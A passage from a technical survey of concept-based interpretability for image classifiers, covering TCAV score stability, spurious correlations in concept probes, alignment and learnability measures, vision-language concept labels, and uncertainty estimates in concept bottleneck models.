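The difference of means is the average activation of the concept images minus that of the random images. A pure $1/N$ decline would be thirtyfold over this range. The difference of means comes fairly close, at about 21-fold, but the decline is only sevenfold for logistic regression and less than twofold for the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly $1/N$ for all the methods and expect some settings to converge slowly, but this description overstates the decline for the support vector machine.

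The TCAV score is less stable than the concept vector because it counts the signs of derivatives. If a zebra photograph's derivative along the vector is almost zero, a tiny shift in the vector can flip the sign and add the photograph to the count or remove it. If ten of 100 photographs flip together in the same direction, the score moves by 0.1 although the vector has hardly changed. In most of the settings that Wenkmann and Garreau tried, the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off. A photograph's sign keeps flipping indefinitely only if its limiting derivative is exactly zero. If the limit is merely close to zero, the sign eventually settles, so some of these plateaus may be slow declines that 300 images are too few to reveal.

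Averaging over runs works better than adding random images to a single run. If each of $s$ runs uses its own random images, the variance of the average score is $1/s$ of the variance of one run. For logistic regression at the same layer, the fitted variance of one run's score is $0.0396/N+0.00134$, where $N$ is the number of random images. One run with 300 random images then has a standard deviation of about 0.038. Averaging ten runs with 30 images each uses the same total number of images and lowers the standard deviation to about 0.016. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 27 runs of 30 images.

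Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs of modest size for a stable score, and one large random set with the difference of means for a stable vector, such as one used to steer a model's behaviour. They give no universal number of images because the constants change with the layer and the software, so choosing the number requires a pilot run on the network being studied.

However, all these runs use the same concept images. If most of the striped objects in those images were photographed on grass, the vector from each run partly represents grass, and the average converges on a mixture of stripes and grass. The t-test in TCAV would not filter out that mixture.

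### Finding horses without having seen one

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to measure how much of a vector's accuracy comes from such companions. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 148 object concepts from Broden, each of which appears in at least 150 images and fills at least 1% of the image area. For "horse", the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
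2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a second probe with these 50 false positives as the "horse" examples, against the same 50 negatives as before.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

Averaged over the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes reached 81% accuracy and the probes trained without any true examples reached 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the most similar pair of different concepts, "countertop" and "toilet", had a cosine similarity of 0.535, and "sink" and "toilet" had 0.44.

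The false positives give some idea of what the probes had learned. Those for "car" showed roads and buildings, and those for "building" suggested that sky mattered. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also took the ordinary "car" vector, removed the part it shared with the false-positive vector, and generated images that matched the remainder. Vegetation and road were much less prominent in these images. The researchers conclude that a significant part of the probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the concept but aren't necessary to it.

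The problem with this inference is that the second probe's examples were selected using the first probe. Activations have far more dimensions than there were training images, and all 148 ordinary probes separated their training sets perfectly. The first vector therefore has all 50 negatives on its negative side, and the false positives are on its positive side because they were selected for being there. It already performs the second probe's task without error, so some similarity between the two vectors was inevitable.

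A toy calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose the activations are pure noise, with equal variance in $d$ independent directions, and pick any vector at all. Take 50 images on its positive side and 50 on its negative side, and compute the difference of means. The cosine between the new vector and the arbitrary one is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{8/\pi}}{\sqrt{8/\pi+\tfrac{2}{50}(d-1)}} .$$

With $d$ around 100, this is 0.62, even though the original vector meant nothing. With $d$ = 1,000, it is 0.24. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the relevant $d$ may be far below the nominal dimension, as it was for the language model in the truthfulness studies. Selection could therefore account for anywhere from a little to much of the 0.62.

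The 74% should be discounted similarly. The first probe was trained on 50 real horses, so the false positives it selects carry some information about real horses. Some of the information that false positives carry is also relevant to the concept. The false positives for "dog" pointed to features of living animals in general, and a probe that learns fur and legs from other animals has learned part of what a dog looks like.

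Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report no control for using the first probe to select the substitute examples. One control would be to choose these examples without the probe, such as street scenes without cars, and pair them with new negatives. Another would be to repeat the whole procedure with a first probe trained on shuffled labels, which would show how much similarity the selection alone produces. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a probe can reach 74% accuracy when its training images never contained the concept. Reporting that a horse probe reached 80% accuracy is therefore not enough to show that its vector represents horses.

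### Measuring alignment directly

Better evidence comes from tests that change the images or check which parts of an image a vector responds to. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure for concept alignment, the degree to which a vector captures the intended concept rather than features correlated with it.

Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been swapped for random images without the concept. A "horse" probe that relies on pasture should fail on these images.

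The segmentation score uses the fact that a linear probe's output is a sum over positions in the image. It is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the outline that annotators drew around the object:

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{m_i\cdot\phi_i^{+}}{\sum_{h,w}\phi^{+}_{i,h,w}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $m_i$ is the object's mask in image $i$ and $\phi_i^{+}$ is the map of positive contributions.

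Augmentation robustness measures how little the vector's response changes when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces its background. If $\Delta z_i$ is the resulting change in the activations and $v$ is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, then

$$R=1-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert}.$$

They used these measures to compare several ways of computing a vector. A segmentation-trained vector learns to reproduce the object's outline, position by position, instead of a yes or no for the whole image. A translation-invariant vector gives each feature the same weight wherever it occurs, so it cannot learn that horses stand in the lower half of the picture. A mixed vector averages the ordinary one and the segmentation-trained one. With 50 positive and 50 negative images, the results were:

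| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Translation-invariant probe | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Translation-invariant, segmentation-trained | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
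| Translation-invariant, mixed | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The ordinary probe falls from 83% to 55%, close to chance, when the background no longer helps. This test involves no false positives, so the selection problem does not arise. However, some of the drop may come from the network rather than the probe, because an object pasted onto an unrelated scene is unusual and may produce unusual activations. Even the best vector in the table scores only 61%, and nobody knows how high an ideal one would score.

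The other two measures have no natural zero. A vector whose positive evidence was spread evenly over the image would have a segmentation score equal to the share of the image that the object fills, so 0.161 could be good for small objects and poor for large ones. Training on outlines also gives a vector an advantage on a score computed from outlines. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions would score about 0.975 on robustness, higher than the ordinary probe, because it is nearly at right angles to any given change. High robustness is therefore useful only if the vector also recognises the concept.

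Translation invariance looks like the easiest improvement, because it raised the ordinary probe's accuracy, hard accuracy and segmentation score without needing object outlines. Segmentation-trained vectors score highest on hard accuracy but recognise fewer objects in normal photographs. They also tend to respond to texture, such as the shiny metal of a car, while the ordinary probe responds more to wheels and road.

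The difference of means has the lowest hard accuracy in the table, yet Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for stable vectors. Stability and alignment are separate properties, and choosing a method for one can reduce the other. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that ordinary and segmentation-trained probes kept improving as the training set grew, while the difference of means did not. If 99 of 100 horse photographs contain grass, the one exception barely shifts the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to accommodate it.

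Concept vectors can still be useful despite these problems. ImageNet has 117 classes for dog breeds, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 classes. With every type of vector they tried, the scores were around 70% for the dog breeds and mostly near 50% for the other classes. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out. They attribute this to poor alignment in those layers, since concepts usually get easier to separate in later layers.

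### Layers, neighbouring concepts and position

It is rarely clear which concepts a network should use to classify photographs. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image contains four small objects, each with a colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". A network can identify every combination correctly only if it tracks the individual concepts, so the experimenter knows which concepts should matter for each class. The paper's small convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy.

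Their first question was whether a vector means the same thing in two layers. They call two vectors consistent if adding one to the activations $a$ of the earlier layer has exactly the effect of adding the other to the later layer, for every input:

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2 ,$$

where $f$ is the part of the network between the layers. They prove that this requires $f$ to be a linear function plus one that repeats with period $v_1$. Common building blocks of networks do not have that form, so exact consistency is more or less ruled out from the start. In a ResNet50, the "striped" vectors from different layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but even a vector optimised to match did so imperfectly.

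For someone reading an explanation, it matters more whether an effect has the same direction in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues score this from 0 to 1, with 1 if the TCAV scores from all the layers are on the same side of the score for random vectors, and 0 if the layers split evenly. The mean was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for 96 pairs of concept and class in the ResNet50. On Elements, 5.5% of the scores were 0 and 23% were 0.5 or lower, compared with 2.1% and 14% in the ResNet50. With eight layers, a score of 0.5 or lower means that at least two are on the opposite side from the rest. For example, "striped" appeared to count towards "tiger" and "leopard" in the last layer tested but not in earlier layers, although the probes for stripes were more than 96% accurate in all of them, so a study that tests only one layer can reach either conclusion.

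One study of entanglement, where one concept's vector also responds to another, trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour and shape were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shape was. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors increased with each version, and in the third they were nearly as similar as two "red" vectors from different runs. The vectors for different colours also pointed away from one another, so the "red" vector also represented "not green and not blue".

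Entanglement changed the TCAV scores. Only stripes and triangles should matter for the class "striped triangles", and in the first version only those two concepts scored high. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues call this misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not use colour.

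That argument is weaker than it looks, because the perfect record shows only that the network doesn't need red to recognise triangles, since it also recognised blue and green ones. If the test images followed the same rule as the training images, every red object in them was a triangle, so a network that used redness as extra evidence for "triangle" would never have made an error as a result. Testing the network on striped red squares would settle whether it uses red. If it classifies them as striped triangles, the high score for "red" was right.

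The effect of position is easier to demonstrate, because the activations of a convolutional layer keep the layout of the image and one can map the length of a concept vector's weights at each location. When Nicolson and colleagues used concept images with stripes only on the left, the weights were concentrated on the left. A network trained on the class "striped triangles on the left" then had high TCAV scores for "striped on the left", while its scores for "striped on the right" often did not differ from chance. With ordinary concept images, the map was even when averaged over many runs, but each vector's own map was patchy and depended on its random comparison images, which is a further reason to average over runs.

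The comparison images can even change what a vector means. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. The probes were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison images were random skin images, and 60–75% accurate when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign altogether. But with the expert-labelled images, the vector for regular vessels resembled the one for irregular vessels more than any other, because both probes had learned to tell lesions with visible vessels from lesions without them. Comparing regular with irregular vessels directly would have tested the intended distinction. The problem was not visible in the TCAV scores, which agreed across layers and matched medical expectations. The team concluded that neither set of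 vectors could support an interpretation.

Later work has found similar effects in ordinary photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their "building" vector responded strongly to the upper corners of the image, possibly detecting whether sky was there. Translation-invariant probes did this much less. A review in *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of celebrity portraits in which "beard" and "necktie" occurred almost only in pictures of men. The vectors for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

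### Testing concepts together

Rane and colleagues attribute these failures to testing concepts one at a time. If a network relies on a patient's sex, and sex is correlated with income in the test data, a probe can predict income from the activations even though the network doesn't use it. Their method, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts together with the outcome that the network predicts.

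It begins by looking for a weighted combination of concepts and a direction in the layer's activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It sets that pair aside, searches what remains for the next one, and stops when a new pair adds less than 1%. Then it divides the variance that each pair explains among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later concept gets only what the earlier ones have left unexplained. The shares at a layer add up to one,

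$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1,$$

where $\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share of concept $c_k$ and $\sigma^2$ is the share that none of the variables explains. Suppose sex alone would explain 30% of the variance in a layer and income alone 10%, of which nine points overlap with sex. If sex has the larger weight, it gets 30% and income gets 1%.

In the clearest test, Rane and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of skin lesions, excluding any that showed the rim of a microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on the rim. They then pasted the rim into a growing share of the melanoma pictures in the test set, from 10% to 90%, which raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always assigned the rim less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12%, and two versions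 of TCAV also assigned the rim substantial importance. When the team trained other classifiers on pictures in which the rim did correlate with melanoma, ICON's figure for the rim in the final scores rose to 43% as the classifiers came to depend on it.

A network used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, but the concepts it relied on were unknown. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. The linear probe's results included sex, but also body mass index and several other factors. After the network was retrained on data in which drinking and sex were uncorrelated, its accuracy was 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which supports ICON's simpler account.

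For a network that estimates age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status highest after age, while ICON assigned it almost no importance. Rane and colleagues used a separate statistical test to check whether the prediction still depended on each of eight concepts, given age and the other seven. The three that passed were the three ICON had ranked highest after age. Blood pressure (p = 0.0065) and household income (p = 0.011) came close to the strict threshold of 0.00625.

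ICON's low rate of false alarms comes partly from its rule for shared variance. In the invented example, income would get 1% even if the network did use it. The rule is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, and it is better suited to finding the most likely main influence than to listing every influence. Their percentages for the skin classifiers also leave out the unexplained variance, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. A concept's share in a hidden layer measures how strongly the concept is present there, not whether the network uses it. The microscope rim showed up in the early layers of the classifier that had never learned to rely on it, and only its disappearance in later layers showed that it did not matter.

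Including the outcome carries a similar risk. A shortcut helps a network because it correlates with the outcome, and if the two almost always occur together in the test data, the analysis can attribute some of the shortcut's effect to the outcome. To measure how much their classifiers had come to rely on the microscope rim, Rane and colleagues used test images in which only 10% of the melanomas had one.

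## Whether the concept can be learned from the data

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" makes sense if the network recognises beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues reason that "bed" should then be no harder to learn than "bedroom". If a network recognises bedrooms well and beds badly, it presumably recognises bedrooms some other way. The team found that most concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are used to explain, and argues that learnability is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

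### A score for rare and common things

Average precision, a usual measure of how well a classifier finds something, depends on how common that thing is. To compute it, one ranks all images by the classifier's score. At each image that contains the concept, one takes the precision, meaning the share of images ranked at least that high that contain the concept, and then averages these values. If the classifier flags a share $R$ of the images with the concept and a share $\varphi$ of the images without it, the precision at base rate $\pi$ is

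$$P=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)\varphi}.$$

A classifier that flags 80% of the images with a concept and 5% of the others has a precision of 0.096/(0.096 + 0.044), or about 69%, when the concept's base rate is 12%, as for dogs in Pascal. At a base rate of 1/365, its precision is about 4%.

In 2012, Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, proposed a correction. They replaced the actual number of objects in a class with a constant $N$:

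$$P_N=\frac{R\,N}{R\,N+F},$$

where $F$ is the number of false detections. Averaging $P_N$ instead of $P$ gives the normalized average precision. The correction can reverse a ranking. One detector had an average precision of 0.41 for people and 0.21 for cows, but the test images contained 4,528 people and only 244 cows. After normalization, people scored 0.21 and cows 0.31.

### Concepts against classes

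Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear classifier for every concept with more than ten positive images, using features from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They took the class scores from the models being explained. To compare concepts with classes, they normalized average precision to a base rate of 1/365 for Broden concepts and Places365 scenes, and 1/200 for CUB attributes and bird species. The median normalized average precision was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scenes, compared with 2.3% for CUB attributes and 65.9% for bird species.

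A random ranking would score only 0.3% at a base rate of 1/365, so these numbers are better than they look. If the scores of images with and without a concept follow bell curves of equal width, 7.6% corresponds to an AUC of about 89% and 37.5% to about 97%. The typical Broden concept is therefore harder to learn than the typical scene, but still learnable. The same conversion gives a much weaker AUC of about 76% for the typical CUB concept.

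The medians leave open whether each class is explained by the easier concepts. To find out, the team used a method from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. The last layer of a scene classifier holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. The method writes this vector as a sum of concept vectors $q_{c_i}$ and a remainder $r$:

$$w_k=s_1q_{c_1}+\dots+s_nq_{c_n}+r,\qquad s_i>0 .$$

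The method adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that leaves the smallest remainder. Multiplying each term by an image's features shows how much each concept contributes to the class score. For a photograph of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21%, "palm" 8%, "tail" 7% and "sheep" 5%, while the remainder contributed 46%.

For ten randomly chosen scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the class with the five concepts that had the largest coefficients. Three of the ten look like this, with normalized average precision in per cent:

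| Scene | Score of the scene | Concepts and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Art gallery | 27.4 | binder 42.6, drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

Of the 50 concepts across the ten scenes, 36 were harder to learn than their scene. Every scene had at least one such concept, and for bathrooms and kitchens all five were harder.

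However, the comparison is uneven. The scene scores come from a network in which every layer was trained to recognise scenes, but the concept scores come from a linear classifier added to an already trained network, sometimes using only about a dozen positive images. "Toilet" might score higher than "bathroom" if a whole network were trained to find toilets.

Zhou and colleagues report a much higher mean average precision for their own concept classifiers, 78.4% for a ResNet18. They trained on the scene network's features at each position in the image, so small objects were not averaged with the rest of the room. They also did not normalize the score, and they trained with one positive example for every 20 negatives. If their test data had a similar ratio, the classifier in the earlier example would have a precision of 44% on it, compared with 4% at a base rate of 1/365. Much of the gap between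 78.4% and 7.6% could therefore come from the difference in base rates.

### Whether a correct explanation needs easy concepts

A concept-based explanation can be exactly right even when the network recognises the class more accurately than any concept in the explanation. Suppose a network has detectors for nine bathroom fittings, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. All nine fittings are present in every bathroom and absent everywhere else. If the network answers "bathroom" whenever at least five detectors fire, it is right 98% of the time, and an explanation that lists the nine fittings is exactly right.

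Real detectors make correlated errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the example shows that a concept need not be as learnable as the class. The network must still carry some information about a concept to use it, but a score of 18.8% for "shower" does not violate this weaker condition.

Low scores still matter when the explanation relies on human labels, as the logistic regression does. The regression adds the weight for "toilet" whenever an annotator marked one, even if the network missed it, as with a small toilet in a mirror. The explanation may describe the network well on average but fail on such images.

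### Why a score is low

A low score can have at least five causes, and most of them concern the test, not the explained network:

| Possible cause | What to measure | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few positive examples | Learning curve, from refitting on growing subsets | The score is still rising with the full dataset |
| Wrong or missing labels | A second, independent annotation of some images | Annotators disagree, and the score is higher where they agree |
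| Features from another network | The same classifier on the explained network's features | The score is higher there |
| Non-linear encoding | A non-linear probe with the same features and labels | It beats the linear probe on held-out images |
| The network lacks the concept | All of the above, in several layers | The score stays low, although another network learns the concept from the same labels |

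A concept can score poorly because its classifier was trained on too few examples. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of labelled images from 40 to 340 in steps of 60 and refitted the concept classifiers each time. Concept scores rose on all four datasets, so a verdict after the first 40 images would have been premature. The test score is also unreliable for rare concepts. Under a 60/20/20 split, a concept with 11 positive images has only about two for testing, and one badly ranked image can halve the score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of environmental, social and governance themes, combines learning curves with 95% intervals from 10,000 random resamples of its sentences. Together they show whether a rise in the curve is larger than the noise.

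Missing labels can sharply lower the normalized average precision of a common concept. Suppose a concept appears in 12% of images and a classifier finds it perfectly, but annotators overlooked it in one of every 20 images that contain it. The overlooked images count as false positives, and lowering the base rate to 1/365 increases their weight. The perfect classifier then scores about 30%, less than the median scene class, or about 4% if the annotators overlooked half of the cases. A class whose real base rate is 1/365 would still score about 95% with one label in 20 missing. The comparison is therefore biased against common objects with incomplete labels. Annotating the highest-ranked "false positives" again would show how large the bias is.

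Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated their test with features from a Places365 network and found no significant difference, so the choice of network probably does not explain the low Broden scores. They do not report such a check for CUB, where it matters more because the model being explained is a concept bottleneck. This kind of model outputs its own concept scores, which can be measured directly. In the 2026 study by Debole and colleagues, a fully supervised bottleneck reached an AUC of 97% on 112 CUB concepts, far above the roughly 76% for the linear classifiers on ImageNet features. The two studies may not have used identical labels, since CUB's attribute labels are noisy and some researchers clean them first.

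**Non-linear encoding.** *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) points out that a network can separate its classes with straight boundaries but have no straight boundary for a concept. For example, four animals might sit at the corners of a square, with zebras and tigers at opposite corners and horses and lions at the other two. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so each class can be separated from the rest. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, so the best linear probe for stripes gets one animal wrong, while a non-linear probe can get all four right.

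A probe that seems to detect stripes may instead be detecting zebras and tigers. Similarly, a non-linear probe could predict "toilet" from the general look of a bathroom. Testing the probes on striped shirts and on toilets in a showroom would help show whether they detect the concept itself or something that usually appears with it.

The probe might also learn to compute the concept itself from raw information in the activations. *Cause and Effect* (2021) trains a non-linear concept classifier at each layer, starting from the explained network's own weights, and takes failure at a layer to mean that the network has "forgotten" the concept there. Success is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have learned the concept during this training. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried several controls on probes for ambition, envy and two other concepts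 in language models. One control trained probes on random labels and tested them on the true ones, but this is nearly certain to give chance accuracy whatever the activations contain. Shrinking the probe is more informative, because a small probe has little capacity to compute the concept itself. Their probes remained accurate with fewer than 80 parameters, down from 4,096 in one of the models, and accuracy was close to chance on the input embeddings, before the model had combined the words.

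### Concepts that vision-language models miss

Many recent bottleneck models avoid human labels by asking a vision-language model, which relates images to text, whether each concept is present. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, checked three such models against human labels. Shapes3d contains computer-generated coloured objects, and CelebA contains portraits of celebrities. The table gives precision and then recall, the share of real cases found:

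| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

The worst results are for plain shapes and colours. Debole and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the words but that the artificial pictures are unlike their training images. They chose small models because larger ones cost more to run, so the figures do not describe the best models of 2026.

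Their later study helps to tell whether the concept is missing or badly read out. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and the usual way to detect a concept is to compare the image's vector with that of a phrase such as "the object is orange". On Shapes3d, two bottleneck models that rely on this matching had concept F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.57. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers kept the CLIP image vectors but replaced the text matching with a Gaussian process, a non-linear method that predicts a label from similar labelled examples. This method scored 0.91 with 340 labelled images, 0.7% of the training set. CLIP's image vectors therefore contained most of the information, but the text matching had failed to extract it.

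That comparison changes two things at once, since the Gaussian process is non-linear and also has human labels. A linear probe with the same labels separates their effects. The probe did about as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and on skin lesions when the image vectors came from DINO, a network trained without labels. In those tests, the difference came from the labels, and non-linearity added little.

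Every method had difficulty with skin lesions. The vision-language bottlenecks scored an F1 of 0.42. The Gaussian process, using CLIP and 340 labelled images, reached 0.67, and a bottleneck trained on all the concept labels reached 0.65. Human labels helped, but since full supervision did no better than 340 labelled images, the remaining errors probably have causes other than text matching, such as rare lesion types or ambiguous pictures.

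Class accuracy does not reveal these problems. One of the text-matching models on Shapes3d had a class F1 of 0.96 but a concept F1 of only 0.57. The 2025 paper makes the same point with a column of concept AUCs, but that column may contain a different measure. Some of its values are as low as 0.17, much worse than guessing, and the 2026 paper gives 0.72 for a model that the 2025 paper lists at 0.31. The F1 scores are therefore safer evidence.

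### When an easy concept is the wrong one

An explanation can be wrong even when its concept is easy to learn. A probe for horses can score well by detecting pastures, as the experiment with false-positive vectors suggested, and the network may not use a concept that a probe detects easily.

A model can even compute a score from the image that doesn't represent any concept. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave bottleneck models random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts, and the models still classified images from 100 ImageNet classes with over 85% accuracy. In these models, one linear layer $W_c$ turns image features $f(x)$ into concept scores and another, $W_f$, turns those scores into classes. Together they compute $W_fW_cf(x)$, a single linear function of the features, which can be as accurate as a classifier without concepts. This holds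 only if there are enough concept scores to carry the information needed for classification. Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the concept encoder so that the choice of concepts affects accuracy.

### Attaching uncertainty to concept scores

Instead of dropping a concept that is hard to learn, a method can report how uncertain its score is. An early example is U-ACE, the method that Piratla and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses CLIP to score each image for a concept, and checks how well the explained network's features can reproduce those scores. If $\cos\theta$ is the similarity between image and phrase in CLIP, and $\cos\alpha$ is the quality of the reproduction, the concept's score and its margin of error are

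$$m=\cos\theta\cos\alpha,\qquad s=\sin\theta\sin\alpha .$$

With $\cos\theta=0.8$ and a perfect reproduction, the score is 0.8 with no error. If the reproduction quality is only 0.8, the score becomes 0.64 ± 0.36. U-ACE then fits a linear formula for the network's class scores and penalises each concept's weight according to that concept's average error. Doubling a concept's error halves the width of the prior on its weight, which shrinks the weight towards zero.

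U-ACE made explanations of a Places365 classifier less dependent on the probe dataset. Piratla and colleagues ranked the concepts for 50 scenes twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal as the probe dataset, and scaled the ranks from 0 to 1. The average difference between the two rankings was 0.41 for both TCAV and a regression on human labels, 0.32 and 0.33 for two other methods based on CLIP, and 0.19 for U-ACE.

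Some of this agreement is automatic, because a method that sets uncertain weights close to zero on both datasets will produce similar results more often. U-ACE also ranks concepts by the estimated weight divided by its standard deviation, so a concept that does not matter and one whose importance cannot be estimated from the images can both rank near the bottom. The user needs to see the weight and the standard deviation separately to tell them apart. The method treats CLIP's scores as accurate, and Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for the possibility that CLIP has not learned a concept well. On images like those in Shapes3d, that could be the largest source of error.

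Newer methods try to separate the reasons for a model's uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." If a model gives a 60% chance that this is praise, it may have been trained on too few such sentences, or people might disagree about the sentence. More data would help only in the first case. The paper's model predicts each concept with five different heads and reports the lowest and highest predictions as an interval. A separate output learns to predict how much annotators disagree. The paper recommends collecting data when the heads disagree, sending the case to a person when the text is ambiguous, and giving no answer when both happen.

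On restaurant reviews, the smallest version's ambiguity output correlated with annotators' uncertainty at 0.74, against at most 0.36 for the older methods, partly because that output was trained on annotator disagreement. Disagreement between the heads correlated with errors at only 0.25, compared with 0.20 for a standard ensemble. The heads share one language model, so if it has lost the relevant information, they may all make the same mistake and produce a narrow interval. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) also trains its ambiguity output on the spread of annotators' answers for each concept. Both approaches need several annotations per example, which most image datasets with concept labels lack.

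Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration examples to build sets of answers that are guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) builds such sets for the class, based on the distance between the predicted concepts and a typical example of each class. The predicted concepts can still be wrong when the set contains the correct class. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) also builds sets for the concepts and removes concept values that are inconsistent with the remaining classes. The guarantee holds on average over examples like the calibration data, and it counts that data's labels as correct even when they are wrong.

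### Keeping only the easy concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Applied to their own ten scenes, this rule would keep 14 of the 50 concepts. No concepts would remain to explain bathrooms or kitchens. The art gallery would keep "binder" and lose "painting", "drawing", "frame" and "sculpture". In the bedroom explanation with 37 concepts, the rule would keep "bed", "sky", "wall" and "ceiling".

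The rule also makes explanations hard to compare. A concept has to score higher than the class it explains, so a poorly recognised class admits more concepts than a well-recognised one. "Valley" scores 19.0%, so it is narrowly excluded for "pasture", which scores 19.2%, but it would qualify for "physics lab", which scores 17.1%. Improving the scene classifier could therefore remove concepts from an explanation even if the network used them as before.

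For an auditor, the omissions are a bigger problem than the odd lists. Shortcuts are often small, rare or badly labelled, and each of these makes them harder to learn. Suppose a lung classifier relies on a faint hospital mark that annotators recorded in a dozen x-rays. The mark would fail the learnability test, and the explanation would list only medical signs. A company could also keep an embarrassing concept out of the explanation, deliberately or not, by choosing a probe dataset in which that concept is rare.

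Piratla and colleagues looked for known incidental features in 40 ImageNet classes, such as the door that helps a network recognise a doormat. U-ACE ranked the known feature in the top ten of 2,020 candidate words for 25 classes and in the top 50 for 36, so an auditor who saw only ten concepts would have missed it in 15 classes. They did not measure how learnable these features were, so it is unknown how many the rule would have removed. Applying the rule to the same 40 classes would show this.

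The rule is more defensible as a limit on what researchers may claim in an explanation. If "shower" has a low score, the researcher should neither claim that the network relies on showers nor leave "shower" off the list as though the network ignored it. The researcher should list it as undetermined, with its score and the number of positive images, so that an auditor knows what to investigate. For the hospital mark, the auditor could collect more marked x-rays, or erase the mark from the existing ones and see whether the diagnosis changes.

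## What happens when concept labels are copied from the class

A learnability score compares a model's concept predictions with concept labels, so it is only as meaningful as those labels. On CUB, the standard benchmark for concept bottleneck models, most studies use labels that describe the species rather than the photograph. A model can predict these labels correctly just by recognising the species.

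### One set of labels per species

CUB's original labels record what one online worker saw in one photograph. For each of 312 attributes, the worker marked whether the bird had it and how certain they were, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). Koh and colleagues found these labels too noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label, even one where a branch hides the wings. They also dropped attributes that too few species had after the vote, which left 112. For their knee x-rays, they kept separate labels for each image.

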